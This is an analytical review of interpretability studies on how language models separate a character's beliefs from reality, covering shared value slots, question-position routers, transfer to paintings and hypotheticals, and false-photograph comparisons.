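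A model could separate a character's belief from the facts by storing believed colours and real colours in different forms, or it could store both in the same form and let the question determine which one it reads. The researchers tested these possibilities by swapping eight-dimensional subspaces at two positions: the value token, which is the colour word that answers the question, and the query position, which is the last token of the question. Their main results come from the base versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with worked examples in the prompt.

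### A shared slot for values

Distributed alignment search first identified a subspace at the value token that controls the answer about Anna. Suppose one prompt says she believes the cup is blue and a second says she believes it is green. Copying the subspace component from the vector at "green" into the vector at "blue" should make the model answer "green" when asked what she thinks.

They then tested the same subspace, without retraining it, on questions about the real colour. If the model stored believed and real colours along different directions, the swap should have had little effect there. Instead, its effect on the reality answer was 0.87 to 0.95 times its effect on the belief answer, while a random subspace scored about 0.03:

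| Model | Accuracy on belief questions | Accuracy on reality questions | Effect on the other kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The result held at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, between a quarter and three quarters of the way through. It also held in Qwen2.5-14B when the prompts described materials instead of colours. Steele and colleagues call the subspace a value slot because it encodes the attributed value but not whether that value is a belief or a fact.

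A researcher who intervened only at the colour words would therefore find no separation between belief and reality, because one subspace controls both answers. The model answers both kinds of question correctly at least 90 per cent of the time, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it confuses the two. The shared subspace is less surprising given the causal mask, which prevents either colour's vector from depending on the question that follows.

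### A router at the question

When a question doesn't specify whether it is about belief or reality, the models usually give the real colour. To change this, the researchers copied a subspace at the final token from a separate prompt that states a belief about a different object in a different colour. If that prompt says "Anna believes the bowl is green", the question about the cup could have three answers:

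| What the copied subspace contains | Answer about the cup |
|---|---|
| The colour of the bowl | "green" |
| A choice to read what Anna believes | "blue" |
| Nothing relevant | "red" |

The answer changed to the believed colour in every case in all three models, and the colour from the other prompt never appeared. The opposite swap worked equally well, changing answers from the believed colour to the real one. With 90 test items per model, a perfect score is compatible with a true rate as low as about 96 per cent, which would still be a very strong effect.

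Steele and colleagues call this subspace a router, because it selects which value the model reads. The router resembles the reference to a drink that Prakash and colleagues found at the final position.

The routers for belief and reality also differ. Using the wrong one recovered at most 0.16 of the right one's effect in the main runs and at most 0.28 in additional runs on Qwen models. Both are below the limit of 0.30 that the researchers set before testing the other model families.

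They also describe the two routers as nearly at right angles, because the cosine of the smallest angle between them is only 0.19 to 0.28. This adds little evidence that the routers are separate, and the failed swaps are much better evidence. Two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.09, so the routers overlap slightly more than they would by chance.

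In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on questions with "believes" also worked on questions with "reckons" and "is convinced". This makes it less likely that the router only detects the word "believes".

### Removing the router from an ordinary run

To test whether the models normally use these directions, the researchers removed each router from ordinary runs:

| Model | Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after removing the matching router |
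|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 0.956 | 0.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 1.000 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 0.77 | 0.02 |

In OLMo-2-7B, removing the non-matching router or a random subspace of the same size changed accuracy by less than 0.01. The non-matching router is the more useful comparison because it also controls answers. The Qwen2.5-7B results are less convincing because the model was often wrong even before the intervention.

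Without the matching router, the model's answers to the reality questions moved towards the believed colour. The model therefore doesn't answer from the facts by default, and seems to need an active selection for reality as well.

As in the three-number network, a misleading direction can sometimes pass a removal test. But these subspaces also didn't transfer the donor's colour, and they specifically affected one kind of question. Both results would be hard to explain if the model didn't normally use these subspaces.

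### Stated and inferred beliefs

The sentence "Anna believes the cup is blue" states the belief directly. In the story where Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. Steele and colleagues call the first kind of belief asserted and the second derived.

They trained one value-token subspace on each kind and tested it on the other. A score of 0 means that it did no better than a random subspace, and a score of 1 means that it worked as well as on the kind it was trained on:

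| Model | Asserted subspace on derived beliefs | Derived subspace on asserted beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

In the base models, the two subspaces share about three of their eight dimensions, and the matching directions within those three are only roughly aligned, at angles of 54 to 58 degrees. The researchers call the two kinds of belief one representation "to a first approximation", which seems a little strong for a score of 0.74. The results do support a substantial overlap, especially since the subspaces came from different kinds of story.

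The two kinds of belief also respond differently to changes in the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer switched to the other colour in 99 per cent of 200 stories in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5 per cent in Mistral-7B. Adding a sentence about what someone saw left an asserted belief unchanged in every Qwen example and in 95 per cent of the Mistral examples.

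The paper concludes that the model fills the slot directly when the story asserts a belief, and uses a lookback to what the character saw when the belief must be derived. The experiment shows that derived answers depend on the description of who saw what, but it doesn't establish a lookback, because any model that answers both versions of the story correctly must change its answer when the painter changes. We would need to intervene inside the model to find out how it derives the answer.

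To see what happens when the two sources disagree, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini 80 stories that state a character's belief about an object's colour and then have someone repaint the object. When the character could see the repainting, the model switched to the new colour 91.2 per cent of the time. When the character couldn't see it, the model kept the stated colour 83.8 per cent of the time. If the story restated the original belief after a visible repainting, the model always returned to the original colour.

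A rule that always chose the last colour would fail when the character didn't see the repainting, and one that always put observation ahead of a stated belief would fail when the story restated the belief. However, the test measures only GPT-4o-mini's answers, so it can't show whether the same slot and router produce them.

### Weaknesses in the router experiments

One control failed on the Qwen models. If the router only selects belief, copying the belief router into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in these models it partly disrupted the answer. The control was uninformative in Mistral-7B, which kept its original answer 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 per cent for a random subspace. The researchers attribute the problem to donor vectors that differ slightly from those the model normally produces for such questions. This explanation is plausible, but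 it also means that the swap changes more than the choice between belief and reality.

The results for the smaller Qwen models also depend on the choice of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version answered both kinds of question accurately enough on only one of five samples, while Qwen2.5-14B did so on all five. The value slot was stable across all the samples, so the dependence on prompts mainly weakens the evidence from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

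The prompts come from a small set of templates. The released dataset, *mental spaces* (Steele, 2026), contains contexts at most 147 characters long, such as "In reality, the girl is green. In the painting, the girl is blue." These prompts largely mark which sentences describe the world and which describe someone's view of it. A longer story rarely labels its facts with "in reality", so the model would have to infer the difference.

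Steele and colleagues also haven't traced the inference about what a character saw to particular attention heads or to a match between queries and keys. They haven't run the query and key test that could show whether the router is a lookback's pointer. For example, they could remove the router's component from a later head's queries and check whether attention moves from "blue" to "red".

### Paintings, dreams and hypotheticals

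A text can give an object two values for reasons other than a character's belief. A flower can be red in reality but purple in a painting, or blue yesterday but white today. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), the same researchers asked whether models use the same mechanism for these cases.

They were testing a disagreement in linguistics. Formal semanticists usually use different logics for beliefs, hypotheticals and fiction, while Gilles Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces treats all three as results of one operation that opens a new context and fills it with values.

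The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace at the query position on one kind of context and applied it to the others. They scored the results with a transfer index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{same}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of answers that changed as intended, calculated separately for contexts of another kind, a random subspace, and contexts of the same kind. If these shares are 0.83, 0.37 and 1.00, respectively, the index is 0.73.

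| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.885 | 0.882–0.889 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.711 | 0.662–0.741 |

The researchers set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for one shared mechanism. All three averages met it, but Qwen and Falcon3 had runs below it. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well than the others. Subspaces trained on past-tense contexts also worked on future-tense ones, changing 81 to 90 per cent of the answers, compared with about 30 per cent for random subspaces.

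Belief didn't stand out from the other contexts. Probes trained to distinguish an alternative context from reality transferred with an accuracy of 0.89 to 0.92 within groups such as past tense and "yesterday", and 0.53 to 0.76 between groups. Transfer between beliefs and hypotheticals was no worse than the average between groups. But most groups contained only two kinds of context, so this comparison could have missed a smaller difference.

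The prompts also didn't test whether the model knows that replacing a name with another name for the same person can make a belief report false, which is why philosophers treat belief as special. Lois Lane can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent flies, even though they are the same man. A model could use one router for beliefs and paintings and still handle such name changes differently in the two cases.

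### What the shared router might select

The routers for belief and reality are almost entirely separate, but a subspace trained on hypotheticals also works on beliefs. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* reconciles the two papers' findings with an account in which reality is the default, and alternative contexts, such as beliefs and hypotheticals, share much of their routing with one another but not with reality.

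A simpler explanation would also fit the results. When a prompt contains only two colours, a subspace that encodes "choose the one that isn't real" would work for beliefs, paintings and dreams without distinguishing between them. A prompt with a real colour, a believed colour and a painted colour would be a better test. If the belief router sometimes selected the painted colour there, it would be selecting any colour that isn't real, whether or not the character believes it.

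The experiments on nested contexts suggest that models can make finer distinctions than real versus unreal. In "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the model has to separate Alice's past belief from her present one. The router for each belief had no measurable effect on questions about the other in two sizes of Qwen2.5 or in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, although the two beliefs shared a value slot in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A router that only distinguished real from unreal would have treated both beliefs alike. But the researchers trained these routers to separate past from present, so the routers may have captured information about tense rather than a complete marker for "Alice's past belief".

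Steele and colleagues found a similar pattern when one character has a belief about another's belief. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the subspace for the first character's belief controlled the second character's belief about it at 0.90 of its own range. In Qwen2.5-14B, the second character's belief had its own router. Each result comes from a single model.

A second concern about the shared router is that the swap might transfer the donor's colour instead of routing. Training rewarded the donor context's value, so a subspace that transferred this value could work across many kinds of context. The researchers tested this for paintings in three Qwen models by giving the donor prompt a different colour. The answer changed to the original prompt's painted colour, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13 per cent of cases. This supports routing for paintings in these models, but the other contexts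 and model families still need the same check.

The choice of models also limits what the transfer scores show about theory of mind. All three have about 3 billion parameters, and without worked examples none could reliably infer a belief from what a character saw. The scores are therefore evidence about contexts that the text states directly. In Qwen2.5-14B, a value-token subspace for inferred beliefs also controlled inferred values in paintings almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996. This suggests that the result of an inference is also stored in a general form, though the evidence comes from only one model.

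A subspace that controls the model's answer about a belief may also not control other uses of that belief. In another test, Qwen2.5-3B had to apply a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Swapping the subspace that controlled the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed who received the object. In Falcon3-3B, the same swap changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. The question "Where will Sally look?" also requires an inference from her belief, so a router that controls the answer to "What does Sally think?" may not control the answer to this one.

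### Beliefs and outdated photographs

A photograph is a useful comparison because it can be out of date but has no beliefs. If someone photographs a cat in a basket and the cat then moves to a box, the photograph still shows the cat in the basket. Psychologists use stories like this as a control for false-belief tasks. In *False belief task*, a brain-imaging study with 33 participants, Mitchell, Jolly and Moran compared twelve stories about false beliefs with twelve about outdated physical representations such as old photographs.

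Sahin applied this comparison to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth. The prompts independently varied what an agent believed, what was true and which answer was correct. Divergence heads track whether an initial representation still matches the current state of the world. They were in the middle layers and mattered for both beliefs and photographs.

These results are evidence against the model having memorised familiar false-belief stories, because the same heads would then be less likely to matter for photographs. They are also evidence against it having heads dedicated to other minds, which shouldn't be needed when the story contains no agent's perspective. But this is undergraduate work on one model, so I would trust it less than the value-slot results, which are supported by three model families. Both tasks could also use the same heads because both involve a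 change over time, and the model might handle beliefs that have nothing to do with an earlier state differently.

It is unclear whether the divergence heads are the source of the router. They distinguish an old state from a current one, while the router selects which of two values to read. The model could use that distinction to set the router, but no experiment has connected the two. A direct test would remove the divergence heads and check whether the router still forms at the question. Applying the belief router to a question about a photograph would show whether belief and photograph questions also share the later selection step.

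Another approach is to look for units that respond more to stories about minds. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) selects up to 1 per cent of all units, choosing those whose activity differs significantly between theory-of-mind stories and control stories. It then sets them to zero and compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of units that hardly distinguish the stories. This can show that the selected units matter, but not whether they are specific to beliefs or useful for any outdated representation. Photograph stories would help here too, because removing units specific to beliefs should damage only the answers about people.

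The evidence suggests that language models store values and handle outdated information using general mechanisms rather than ones specific to belief. The same may be true of selecting between contexts, though the evidence for this is weaker. The step most likely to be specific to belief is working out what a character knows from what they saw, but even that could be a general way of tracking which information reached which recipient.

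Comparing a story about a character with one about a camera could separate these possibilities. In one story, Carol watches Anna paint the cup blue and leaves before Ben paints it red. In the other, a camera records Anna painting the cup blue and switches off before Ben paints it red. "Blue" is the right answer both to what color Carol thinks the cup is and to what color it is in the recording. If the same heads and queries carry the information about what Carol saw and what the camera recorded, even this step doesn't require a mechanism specific to minds.
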